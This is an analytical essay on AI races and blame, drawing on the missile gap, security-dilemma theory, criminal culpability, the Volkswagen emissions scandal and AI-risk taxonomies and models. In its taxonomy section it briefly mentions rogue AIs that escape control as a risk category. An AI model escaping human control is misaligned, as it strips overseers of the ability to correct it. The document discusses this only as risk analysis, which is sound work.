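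The people who spread the story of an AI race often gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The companies may still believe it, as McNamara thought the Air Force had believed its own missile estimates.

Chinese developers' stated aims weaken the argument. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate aim. The state has also treated AI as strategically important. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites reports that Beijing had told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States and that the Bank of China had announced a 1 trillion yuan investment.

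None of this establishes that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign of it in China's public statements or actions. But a government that was racing secretly could look much the same in public. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that Beijing makes policy behind closed doors, so scholars have to infer its intentions from official messages and successive revisions of its rules.

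Computing power is easier to observe than intentions. Chinese developers have far less of it than the leading American companies, because American export controls restrict their access to the best chips and China cannot yet make enough of its own. This shortage makes a sudden Chinese victory less likely, but it is weak evidence of what China wants. The Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers in mid-1961 and wanted hundreds. The analysts who believed in the missile gap had seen that the Soviet Union could build missiles and assumed that it was doing so. It would be the same mistake in reverse to conclude that China does not want to win because it is short of chips.

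The false-belief argument is therefore strong against the claim that both governments are already sprinting for superintelligence, but it only weakly supports the claim that there is no race at all. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a passage stating that the existing race to AGI is mainly between companies based in the United States. Better information about Beijing would not relieve the pressure those companies put on one another, though it would deprive them of one argument against regulation.

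### How an imagined race becomes real

Unlike cod, a rival can react to a mistaken belief about it. The August 2026 model of states that choose between building and holding back illustrates this. In its example with a 20% risk of catastrophe, each government holds back only if it thinks the other is more than 44% likely to do the same.

1. Washington wrongly puts the chance at 30%, so it starts building.
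2. Beijing sees this. Holding back alone would now cost it more than building, so it builds as well.
3. Washington's analysts report, correctly, that China is racing.

Before the second step, accurate information given to Washington alone would have prevented the race, because Washington would have held back if it had put the chance at 60%. After that step, the same kind of information is useless because the belief has become true. The error has become a trap that neither government can escape by acting alone. Rendall and colleagues fear this sequence when they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted. President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", is the sort of evidence Beijing would have to weigh.

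The remedy also depends on which game the two countries are playing. At a risk of 5%, the United States would still gain by building alone, so learning that China is holding back would give it no reason to stop. A government that wants to win may even see a slow rival as an opportunity.

It makes sense to start by gathering information, which is easier than negotiating a treaty, can be done without the other side's consent, and shows whether a treaty is needed. In the missile-gap years, the most useful evidence concerned things that a large missile programme would have needed. A Chinese AI project big enough to overtake the American companies would probably need vast numbers of chips, new power supplies and enormous data centres. Analysts can look for all of these, though better algorithms could reduce the amount required. Evidence about intentions is harder to get. It would have to come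 from regular contact between officials and researchers, and from people in Washington with no financial interest in selling missiles or AI models.

Each side in an arms race needs to know what the other is doing now and to have some assurance about what it will do next. George Rathjens of MIT wrote in 1969, in a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk, that reducing uncertainty about an adversary's "intentions and capabilities" was indispensable to slowing an arms race. Satellites helped the United States and the Soviet Union learn about each other's capabilities. To be surer of each other's intentions, they had to negotiate limits that each could check, and they did not sign the first such limits on long-range missiles until 1972.

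## Harm from intent, and the claim of having no choice

Harm from intent is harm that an actor would keep causing even with accurate information and a guarantee that its competitors would hold back, because the harmful conduct serves the actor's own goals. For example, a fish farmer who wants to buy his neighbour's site cheaply could pour waste beside the neighbour's intake pipe every night until the neighbour sells. He already knows what the waste does, and he isn't polluting to keep up with other owners, so neither an explanation of the damage nor a promise that every other owner will run a filter would stop him.

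Few cases are this plain. More often the actor wants something else, such as money or a lead over a rival, and accepts that getting it will cause harm.

### Degrees of fault

Criminal lawyers have precise terms for this range. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, has four. They replaced words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* points out, had no fixed meaning. From most to least blameworthy, they are:

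| Term | The actor's state of mind | An example on the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the harm is the actor's conscious object | An owner poisons his neighbour's fish to make him sell |
| Knowledge | The actor is aware that the harm is practically certain | Steve switches off his filter, knowing what it costs the others |
| Recklessness | The actor consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | An owner hears that his waste tank may be cracked and doesn't look |
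| Negligence | The actor should be aware of such a risk but isn't | An owner never thinks of inspecting the tank |

For recklessness and negligence, the conduct must also fall grossly short of what a law-abiding or reasonable person would do.

When people argue about whether a company or a minister "meant" to do harm, they are often thinking only of purpose, and a denial of purpose is usually true. The Canadian minister who set the 1989 cod limit far above what the scientists' rule implied did not want to destroy the fishery, but he could still have been reckless. A developer that sees a 10% chance of catastrophe and carries on has neither purpose nor knowledge in the Code's sense, because 10% is far from practically certain. Whether it is reckless depends largely on whether the risk is "unjustifiable". A developer that says a less careful rival would otherwise build the same system is arguing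 that the risk is justified.

Fault and competition are separate questions. Steve acts knowingly, but he is also in a coordination failure that he would vote to end. Documents proving that a company knew about the harm therefore rule out an innocent mistake, but not a coordination failure.

### Frightened states and greedy ones

Scholars of international relations have long faced a similar problem, because a state that arms out of fear can look like one that arms for conquest. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, the political scientist Robert Jervis set out two models of how conflicts start.

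In the spiral model, one state threatens another, expecting it to back down, but the other becomes frightened or angry and turns more hostile. The first concludes that its threat was too mild and makes a bigger one, and this continues until two states with minor differences are close to war. Conciliation is the remedy for such a spiral, but in the deterrence model it causes the trouble. One state makes concessions, expecting goodwill in return. The other takes them for weakness, demands more, ignores the warnings that eventually follow, and goes too far.

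*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a 2017 MIT OpenCourseWare course handout, gives two questions for choosing between the models: whether the other state has large aims beyond those it declares, and whether it sees itself as an aggressor. Firmness is safest against a state that knows it is an aggressor, because it is only probing to see whether anyone has noticed. Conciliation may be safer with an aggressor that doesn't see itself as one, because it takes resistance for an unprovoked attack. The handout's example is Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II, which it describes as forgetting each act of aggression as soon as it was over.

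Spirals can start without any misjudgement. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy, which had to be large enough to keep shipping lanes open and so could also raid anyone's coast. The dilemma is worse when leaders don't understand it. In 1949 hearings, Senator Tom Connally compared the NATO treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. On that reasoning, any Soviet objection proved that the Soviet Union was planning an attack.

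In *Rational Theory of International Politics*, the political scientist Charles Glaser builds a general theory that separates states that want only security from "greedy" ones, which would expand even if they were already safe. A state's best policy depends on which kind it faces and how much it knows about the other state's motives. Glaser (2024) notes in *Fear Factor* that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, and that an insecure state is harder to handle. Weapons that would deter a greedy state may frighten an insecure one into arming.

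Randall Schweller, another political scientist, objected in the 1990s that if all states wanted only security, none would have anything to fear. He concluded that the dilemma arises only if some state is greedy, and that the greedy state is then the cause of the trouble. This is right if everyone's motives are known, but in the real world they are not, and a small doubt is enough to make peaceful states arm. Suppose that a state loses 5 by arming and would lose 100 by being unarmed beside a greedy neighbour. It should arm if it sees more than a 5% chance that the neighbour is greedy. Two peaceful states that each put the chance at 10% will both arm, and neither will learn anything about the other's motives, because a greedy state would have armed too.

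Even if a state could prove that its intentions were peaceful, the proof might not hold for its next leaders, since Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors. Schweller's point survives in a weaker form, since states would hardly fear greed if no state had ever been greedy. Anyone who explains a rivalry as a security dilemma should therefore be able to say what each side feared and why that fear lasted. Rosato takes the furthest opposing position in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that great powers are always in the dilemma and almost always compete because of it. If so, competing is not evidence that a great power is greedy.

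### Offering an agreement

One way to tell fear from greed is to offer a verifiable agreement that protects the other side's safety. A party that competes only out of fear can be expected to accept, since the agreement removes its reason to compete. An aggressor wants something other than safety, so it can be expected to refuse, or to sign and then cheat.

The Washington naval agreements of 1922 came close to such an offer. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands other than Hawaii. Japan's fleet would be too small to win far from home, and an American fleet would have no strong base from which to attack Japan. By signing, both governments gave good evidence that they were then willing to accept each other's security. But Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the naval treaty.

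Hitler signed agreements and broke them. According to Jervis, the British were inclined to believe that his grievances were limited and legitimate, partly because of what they thought had caused the First World War. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France let him take the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia, which he had called his last territorial demand in Europe. Six months later he occupied Prague. The concession did reveal that his aims were not limited, but Czechoslovakia lost its border defences in the process.

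The test's main weakness is that a frightened party may also refuse an agreement if it can't check that the other side is complying. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, and would have given up its own bombs once inspections were in place. The Soviet Union refused. Ambition could explain the refusal, but accepting would have meant trusting a rival that already knew how to build a bomb. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, doubts that any reasonable offer would have persuaded Stalin to go without nuclear weapons. A party may also fear inspection itself. When President Eisenhower suggested in 1955 that each country let the other photograph it from the air, Khrushchev called this spying, and inspection would also have exposed how weak his forces were.

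How much an observer can learn from a refusal therefore depends on the offer. Suppose the observer thinks a state is equally likely to be frightened or an aggressor. If both sides can check the agreement, a frightened state accepts it 90% of the time and an aggressor 10%, so a refusal should raise the observer's estimate that the state is an aggressor to 90%. If neither side can check it, perhaps only 30% of frightened states accept, but 60% of aggressors do, because they can cheat. A refusal should then lower the estimate to about 36%.

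Jervis suggests that states can reduce the risk of being cheated by breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones. Each side can then see whether the other kept its word last time, and loses little if it did not. He also observes that a state that could survive being cheated can trust more easily. A strong party's refusal to cooperate is therefore better evidence of bad motives than a weak party's.

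In what Jervis calls a "deep" security dilemma, two states would both give up expansion in return for safety, but no arrangement would make both feel safe. For example, if each feels secure only with a larger army than the other, no treaty can satisfy both. Conciliating such a state can be as fruitless as appeasing an aggressor, even though its motives are defensive.

Whether an action seems to come from greed or fear can also depend on how far back one traces the motive. Some historians believe Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to press the Americans over West Berlin, which sounds like greed. But Jervis thinks he cared about Berlin because he wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which sounds like fear. Jervis concludes that the Cold War had elements of a security dilemma, especially in the arms competition after the mid-1960s,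 but was fundamentally a clash of social systems. He argues that behaviour alone rarely revealed the motive, so historians needed the archives.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

Companies and governments often say that competition left them no choice. Such a claim of compulsion may be true or false, and the usual version, that someone else would have done the same thing, needs several premises:

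1. **Someone else would do it.** People often say "would" when they mean "might". If there is a 70% chance that a rival would launch a dangerous product, a company that holds back still has a 30% chance of preventing the harm.
2. **They would do it as soon and as badly.** A rival that needs two more years gives everyone else two years to prepare. A rival may also be more careful.
3. **Their decision does not depend on ours.** Three companies might each launch only because they expect the other two to. Each is right about its rivals, yet all three would stop if they could stop together.
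4. **No agreement could hold everyone back.** A company that has never proposed one is poorly placed to say so.
5. **Holding back would cost more than we could bear.** Without this premise, restraint might be useless, but the company still had a choice.

A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, shows how easily people can assume the fourth premise without noticing. It discussed a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, the advantages might cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money. The memorandum therefore favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build, which by its own reasoning would have been better for Britain than both building.

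An actor's sincerity is little help in judging the claim. The MIT handout cites a finding from psychology that people tend to put their own aggressive acts down to circumstances, and applies it to states, which believe that the other side forced their hand and assume that the other side knows it. "Nobody was to blame" is also a comfortable conclusion for everyone involved, as Jervis notes of the Cold War. Conduct is a better guide:

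| Conduct | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that would bind every competitor | The actor asks for them and says what terms it would accept | It lobbies against them |
| Monitoring | It lets outsiders check what it is doing | It refuses checks that its rivals accept |
| Response to rivals | It slows down when they do | It keeps going, or uses the chance to pull ahead |
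| Size of its lead | It takes risks only when rivals are close | It races on with a safe lead |

Each kind of evidence can mislead. A company gives up nothing by asking for a rule that the legislature is sure to reject, and a large company may want a rule because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Its lobbyists' statements about a particular bill are more informative than its chief executive's statements about regulation in general. A company may also fail to slow down because it hasn't yet learned that its rivals have slowed down.

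A safe lead is hard to define. In January 1939, when Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defence, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what further arms could be for. He was right to infer that Germany was arming to attack, but states often draw this inference wrongly because they underestimate how threatening they look to others. When Americans debated the hydrogen bomb ten years later, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

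The first premise was true in that case. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that American restraint would not have stopped Stalin, who would have taken it for a trick or weakness. But the claim of having no choice also depended on the fifth premise, which the advisers disputed.

### Distance from the harm

A person can also escape blame by arranging for somebody else to face the hard choice. In *Power Buys You Distance From The Crime* (2019), the blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand argues that blame should be roughly proportional to a person's power to change a situation, but that people can use that power to avoid blame. Suppose a shoe company looks for cheap suppliers, they look for cheaper ones, and several contracts down the line a factory owner locks workers in. If the owner paid fair wages, he would lose the order to a factory that did not. The company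 enslaves no one itself, but its chief executive gains more from the arrangement than the owner does and could change it by bringing production in-house, though customers might then buy a cheaper brand.

The factory owner's claim of having no choice may well be true, but the same claim is much weaker coming from the executive who set the price. An investigator who looks only at the factories will see a coordination failure and miss the person who could end it. Investigators have to test the claim separately at each level, starting with whoever sets the targets.

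Information also gets lost between bosses and their subordinates. Van Nostrand quotes *Moral Mazes*, Robert Jackall's 1988 study of corporate managers, on bosses who push details down to their subordinates. A boss rejects one plan after another, saying "I think you can do better than that", until the subordinate works out what the boss wanted all along. The boss never has to hear what the plan involves. Subordinates who know the details get blamed when something goes wrong.

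The *Model Penal Code* partly prevents people from escaping liability by avoiding knowledge. If an offence requires knowledge of a fact, a person who is aware of a high probability that it is true counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes it is false. An executive who strongly suspects forced labour and avoids asking is therefore treated much like one who has read a report confirming it. An executive who never suspected it is at most negligent, which gives executives a reason to build organisations in which they don't hear about anything suspicious.

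Excuses of this kind become less believable with repetition. A commenter on *Power Buys You Distance From The Crime* imagines an owner telling a robot to fetch the nearest big apple. The owner's apples are all small, so the robot climbs the fence and takes one of the neighbour's. The owner can call this an innocent mistake once. If it keeps happening, he knows that his instruction leads to theft, and if he also tells the robot not to be seen, he shows that he intends it.

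Managers who put pressure on their staff don't always benefit from it. To meet sales quotas, staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Van Nostrand first used this as an example of executives profiting from fraud they never ordered, then corrected herself when a reader pointed out that the bank had made only about $2 million from the accounts over five years. The bank was fined $185 million. The executives got the appearance of growth, so the fraud looks more like the result of a badly designed target than a scheme to enrich the bank.

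Another commenter objected to the essay's whole approach, arguing that asking whom to blame starts a fight over status and distorts any attempt to understand what happened. He would instead ask what incentives people create by blaming a particular person. Van Nostrand agreed that blaming people who are only responding to incentives does harm, but she did not want to give up the question of blame entirely. The commenter's question is compatible with her main point, since blaming only the factory owner gives the shoe company an incentive not to ask.

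### Volkswagen's diesels

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting about 480,000 diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. The pollution controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The company soon admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

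Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. According to the facts it agreed with prosecutors, supervisors realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet a stricter American limit and attract enough buyers, so they had engineers write the software instead. The Code judges fault separately for each part of an offence. The software's purpose was to cheat the test. Excess pollution on the road was practically certain, so those who understood the software caused it knowingly. Nobody wanted the illness that followed, but those who disregarded the risk of it were reckless.

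Competition gave Volkswagen a motive to cheat on emissions tests, since it wanted to become the world's largest carmaker and was selling Americans on "clean diesel", but it still had a choice. Mazda postponed its American diesel more than once because it could not get the performance it wanted within the emissions limits, and it stayed in business. When researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesels on American roads, two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, but a BMW generally met it. Volkswagen could also have borne the loss of the affected American sales, which averaged about 70,000 cars a year at a company that sold some 10 million vehicles in 2014.

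The American limit bound every carmaker, so it was already the kind of agreement a trapped company should want. Volkswagen accepted it and cheated. Cheating alone would prove little, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma also gains by breaking a rule nobody can enforce. But such a company should welcome better tests that would catch its rivals too. When regulators asked about the high emissions readings from road tests in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a repair that did not solve the problem.

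The rest of the industry makes the case harder. In 2016 the British government published tests of 37 diesel models. It found no other maker using Volkswagen's kind of software, but on the road the models built to the newest standard emitted on average about six times the laboratory limit. Many makers had set their pollution controls to work less in cold weather, which they said protected the engine. These cars passed Europe's official test because it took place in a warm laboratory.

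Carmakers' lobbying suggests that they, like the farmers on the river, were mostly saving money at the expense of people outside the industry. Competition could have played a part, since a maker that paid for controls that worked on the road would have had higher costs and no better official results. But if a race to the bottom had been the main cause, carmakers should have welcomed a road test that bound them all. European manufacturers instead pressed for looser limits and more time, and in October 2015, a month after the scandal broke, EU governments agreed that new models could at first emit 2.1 times the limit on the road. Some of the manufacturers' objections may have been about what engineers could achieve by the deadline.

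That month Michael Horn, who ran Volkswagen's American business, told Congress that the software was the work of "a couple of software engineers". The guilty plea contradicted him by tracing the software to supervisors. In 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud. How much the most senior executives knew, and when, is still disputed.

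## Combining the tests and dividing responsibility

Most people who classify harms from AI use one of a few published schemes, and seldom begin by asking what would have prevented the harm. The schemes differ in where they place competitive races.

### Where existing schemes put a race

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to classifying every AI risk as either misuse or an accident. Both labels refer to the last step before the harm, either a person abusing a system or a system misbehaving. They added a third category, structure, for harm that comes from the situation people are in. They illustrated it with one reading of the origins of the First World War, in which interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them, yet they may have helped to start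 and spread the war.

A structural risk stays about the same when one party behaves differently, but a change in a malicious person's motives, or more care from an engineer, could greatly reduce the risk of misuse or accident. An AI race is therefore structural. So are monopolies, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention because AI may favour big companies. A regulator who knew only that a harm was structural couldn't tell whether to help competitors reach an agreement or to break up a dominant company.

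*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that structural risk overlaps with accident and misuse risk and can have vague boundaries. The choice of label also affects who gets the blame, so a company under investigation might prefer to call a problem structural. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x risk dichotomy* that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

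*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies harms with a decision tree. The first question is whether one unified group is mainly accountable for creating the technology. If not, the harm is classed as "diffusion of responsibility", as in the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies wiped more than $1 trillion off American shares in minutes. If so, the next questions are whether the group's members expected a major effect on society, whether they expected a substantial risk, and whether they meant to do harm. The harm is classed as "willful indifference" if they foresaw the risk but didn't want the harm.

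Critch and Russell put the production web under diffusion of responsibility. A race between a few large developers is harder to place. Suppose one of them, hurried by its rivals, releases a model it knows to be risky, and the model causes a disaster. One company built the model, expected it to have a large effect, foresaw the danger and didn't want the disaster. Their decision tree classifies this as wilful indifference, the same category it gives a monopolist that ignored the same danger for profit, so the classification leaves out the pressure from rivals.

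*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four sources of risk: malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures, and rogue AIs that escape control. It describes the race as pressure to deploy AI unsafely "despite this being in no one's best interest", which assumes without proof that racing serves none of the competitors. The list omits deadlock, in which the competitors would rather race than stop. It also omits ordinary market power, although it includes the concentration of power through censorship and surveillance under malicious use.

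Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that the sources feed one another. In one of their examples, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, somebody leaks its model, and a person with bad intentions gets hold of it. That event belongs under three of the four headings. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a similar list and warn that evidence for one step in such a chain doesn't automatically support the rest. For example, proof that a leak occurred doesn't show that rivalry caused the poor security.

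*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is the largest collection, with 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks as of March 2026. It classifies the cause of each risk by whether a human or an AI brought it about, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. These categories provide no way to record a race as a cause. Competitive dynamics appears instead in a separate list that sorts risks by the kind of harm, next to the centralisation of power.

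The database counts an outcome as intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal. This puts Steve, who switches off his filter to save $300, in the same category as an owner who poisons his neighbour's fish. About 21% of the coded risks went under "Other" because their source was ambiguous or involved both people and AI. Slattery and colleagues also acknowledge that the database doesn't capture how risks interact.

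### How serious experts think the race is

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists to rate the database's 24 kinds of risk. They ran three rounds of a Delphi study in late 2025, a method in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Participants gave detailed ratings only for risks they said they knew about.

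The 68 respondents who claimed expertise in competitive dynamics rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5 on average, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carried on as before. Their estimate fell to 7% if practical, cost-effective precautions were taken.

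For the centralisation of power, the estimate fell only from 18% to 11%. Saeri and colleagues caution that an estimate may fall further just because it started higher, but centralisation started slightly higher and still fell less. The experts may have thought that calming a race is easier than breaking up a monopoly. The comparison is rough, though, because different people rated the two risks and the margins of error are several percentage points wide.

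When the whole panel chose its top three worries, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. Racing causes harm through other risks on the list, such as cyberattacks and uncontrolled systems, so people may have picked those instead. Because the risks overlap, it would be wrong to add up the percentages or read 16.6% as the share of AI risk that comes from racing. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do.

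### Four tests in one table

The table compares the tests from the sections on rivalry, monopoly, error and intent. Replacing the actor means putting another ordinary person or company in the same position with the same files. The agreement would stop the harmful conduct by every competitor and let them check on one another.

| Cause of the harm | Someone else replaces the actor | The actor alone gets accurate information | An independent competitor enters | The actor gets the offer of a verifiable agreement |
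|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap | Harm continues | Harm continues | Harm usually gets worse | Actor accepts and the harm ends |
| Monopoly | Harm continues | Harm continues | Harm lessens | Actor refuses |
| Error | Harm ends if the mistake was personal, but may continue if it is in the files or routines | Harm ends | Little change | Actor may accept, and inspections may expose the mistake |
| Malice | Harm ends | Harm continues | Little change | Actor refuses, or signs and cheats |

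No column is enough by itself. Replacing the actor, for example, leaves both a trap and a monopoly in place. Whoever buys Steve's farm can save the same $300, and whoever buys the only fish farm in town can still charge $7 a fish. Replacement often ends harm from both error and malice, so harm that stops when an executive leaves could have come from either.

Providing accurate information identifies error but does not distinguish between a trap, a monopoly and malice. Adding a competitor distinguishes a trap from a monopoly but has little effect on error or malice. Offering an agreement distinguishes a trap from a monopoly and from malice, but a mistaken party may accept the agreement just as a trapped one would. During the missile-gap years, for example, treaty inspections would have corrected the American estimates, and an observer could easily have credited the treaty with ending a race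 that was largely imaginary.

The information and competitor columns are enough to tell the four rows apart, but those rows leave out a fifth case, the plain externality. The farms upriver from the village match trapped farms in the first three columns and differ only in the last, because they would refuse a pact. Yet they bear the villagers no malice and may have no market power.

Some tests are also too dangerous to run, such as adding a developer to a race towards superintelligence to see whether the risk goes up. An investigator can start by giving the actor the facts, then offer an agreement if the conduct continues. An actor that refuses fair and verifiable terms is probably not trapped by competition. If the harm then continues after the people in charge leave, malice becomes less likely, and market power or a plain externality becomes more likely.

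Many real cases belong in more than one row. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected the victim in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

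A replacement engineer would have faced the same pressures. The engineers might have welcomed a rule requiring every company to keep the emergency brake on in its test cars, since it would have removed their fear of looking worse than the competition. But they would still have worried that the chief executive would close the unit, and that worry could have led to other shortcuts even if Uber had been the only company testing self-driving cars.

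### When a rival would have done the same

Each column of the table changes one thing to test whether the harm would still happen. Lawyers call this the but-for test. It works well on the original lake, where each of Steve's neighbours would have $1 more a month without Steve's waste.

The but-for test fails when there are more causes than the harm needed. Suppose the fish die only if at least 600 farms pollute, and all thousand do. If Steve had kept his filter on, 999 farms would still have polluted and the fish would still have died. The same is true of every other owner, so under the but-for test no owner caused the deaths.

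The NESS test avoids this result. The legal scholar Richard Wright named it in 1985, as short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A factor counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough for the harm, but would not have been enough without that factor. The waste from Steve and any 599 other polluters is enough to kill the fish, but without Steve's it isn't. Steve is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so are the other 999.

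NESS also deals with the excuse that somebody else would have done it. Suppose one company releases an AI system in March that causes a disaster, and a rival was going to release an equally dangerous one in April. Without the March release, there would still have been a disaster a month later. Under NESS, the April release can't be part of the sufficient set because it hadn't happened, so only the first company caused the disaster. The rival's planned release does affect how much good the first company could have done by holding back.

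The same problem can hide the role of competition. For example, a company might cut its safety testing from twelve weeks to four when it faces a close rival and its managers get a large bonus for launching early. Either pressure alone would have been enough to produce the cut. A binding agreement with the rival would change nothing because the managers would still want their bonus, and abolishing the bonus would change nothing because the rival would still be close. An investigator who tries one change at a time will conclude that neither pressure mattered. If both actually influenced the decision, NESS counts both as causes, and reversing the cut requires removing them together.

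NESS doesn't measure how much each cause contributed, and it can identify so many causes that nobody feels responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, from diffusion, in which several parties are. Diffusion often leads to a "circle of blame" in which each party points to the next. For the thousand polluters, the but-for test produces a gap, while NESS produces diffusion. *No One to Blame* (2026) finds diffusion at several levels of AI development, from teams inside one company to the chain of suppliers, developers and users. It lists deliberate blame-shifting as a separate problem.

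Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to judge responsibility for a risk by who is able to reduce it and who has a duty to, as well as who contributes to the harm. For nearly every risk, the experts rated developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies as most responsible. They rated users and the public as the most exposed to harm and among the least responsible for preventing it.

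In a trap, the developers have the most ability to reduce the risk, but they lose ground to competitors by doing so. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition may also tempt them to press governments for weaker rules. A developer still has duties it can carry out alone, such as telling outsiders what it knows and saying which rules it would accept. But only a government, or the developers together, can remove the penalty for restraint. The more a case looks like a trap, the more of the responsibility for ending it falls on those who can bind all the competitors.

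### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is a common measure of how much a group loses by failing to coordinate, which causation alone doesn't show. It is the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost the group could achieve. The computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced it in 1999.

On the lake, the only equilibrium is for every farm to pollute, which costs each of them $1,000 a month in lost earnings. They do best if they all filter, at $300 each. The price of anarchy is therefore $1,000,000 divided by $300,000, or about 3.3. Whenever the farms are in a dilemma, the price of anarchy is *nd*/*c*, where *n* is the number of farms, *d* is the cost to each farm of one farm's waste, and *c* is the cost of a filter.

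In the deadlock version of the lake example, polluting is both the equilibrium and the outcome with the lowest total cost for the group. The price of anarchy is therefore 1, which is the correct value when the farms gain nothing by coordinating.

The supermarket's bonus makes the game a stag hunt, in which the best available outcome is also an equilibrium. The same ratio for the best equilibrium, called the price of stability, is therefore 1, although the lake still dies in the worst equilibrium. A large gap between the two ratios suggests that the parties could avoid most of the loss by trusting each other, without fines.

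The price of anarchy depends on what we count as a cost and whose costs we include. If we measure it by profits, the farms fall from $700 to nothing, and the ratio is infinite. Suppose instead that the river carries all the waste to the village, where each farm does $1,000 of damage. If we count everyone's costs, the price of anarchy is again 3.3, even though the farmers bear none of the damage. A calculation meant to measure a trap has to include only the competitors' own costs.

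### Dividing the risk in a race

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to measure a similar gap for AI developers and divide it between two causes. Gan's model covers three labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

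When the labs race, each spends half its computing power on capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule instead sets the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their joint expected value, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. The extra time helps because safety knowledge keeps building up while capability advances slowly.

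Two forces make the labs go faster than the common rule would allow. One is the contest for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win by finishing early. The other is what Gan calls the hazard externality: each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates for all three. Gan also works out what would happen with only one of these forces present. (The 37 months in the table follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

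| Forces present | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The hazard externality is like the waste in the original lake example. The contest adds competition, which turns the coordination failure into a multipolar trap.

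Competing for the prize and bearing only part of the danger have such a large combined effect because one multiplies the other. Gan compares how much safer a month's delay has to make the industry before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, the delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 0.25% of its current value, which matches the monthly discount rate. A lab that bears only a third of the danger needs three times as much, 0.75%. A lab that bears all the danger its own research creates but competes for the prize needs 2.75%. A lab that competes and bears only a third of the danger needs three times that, about 8.3%.

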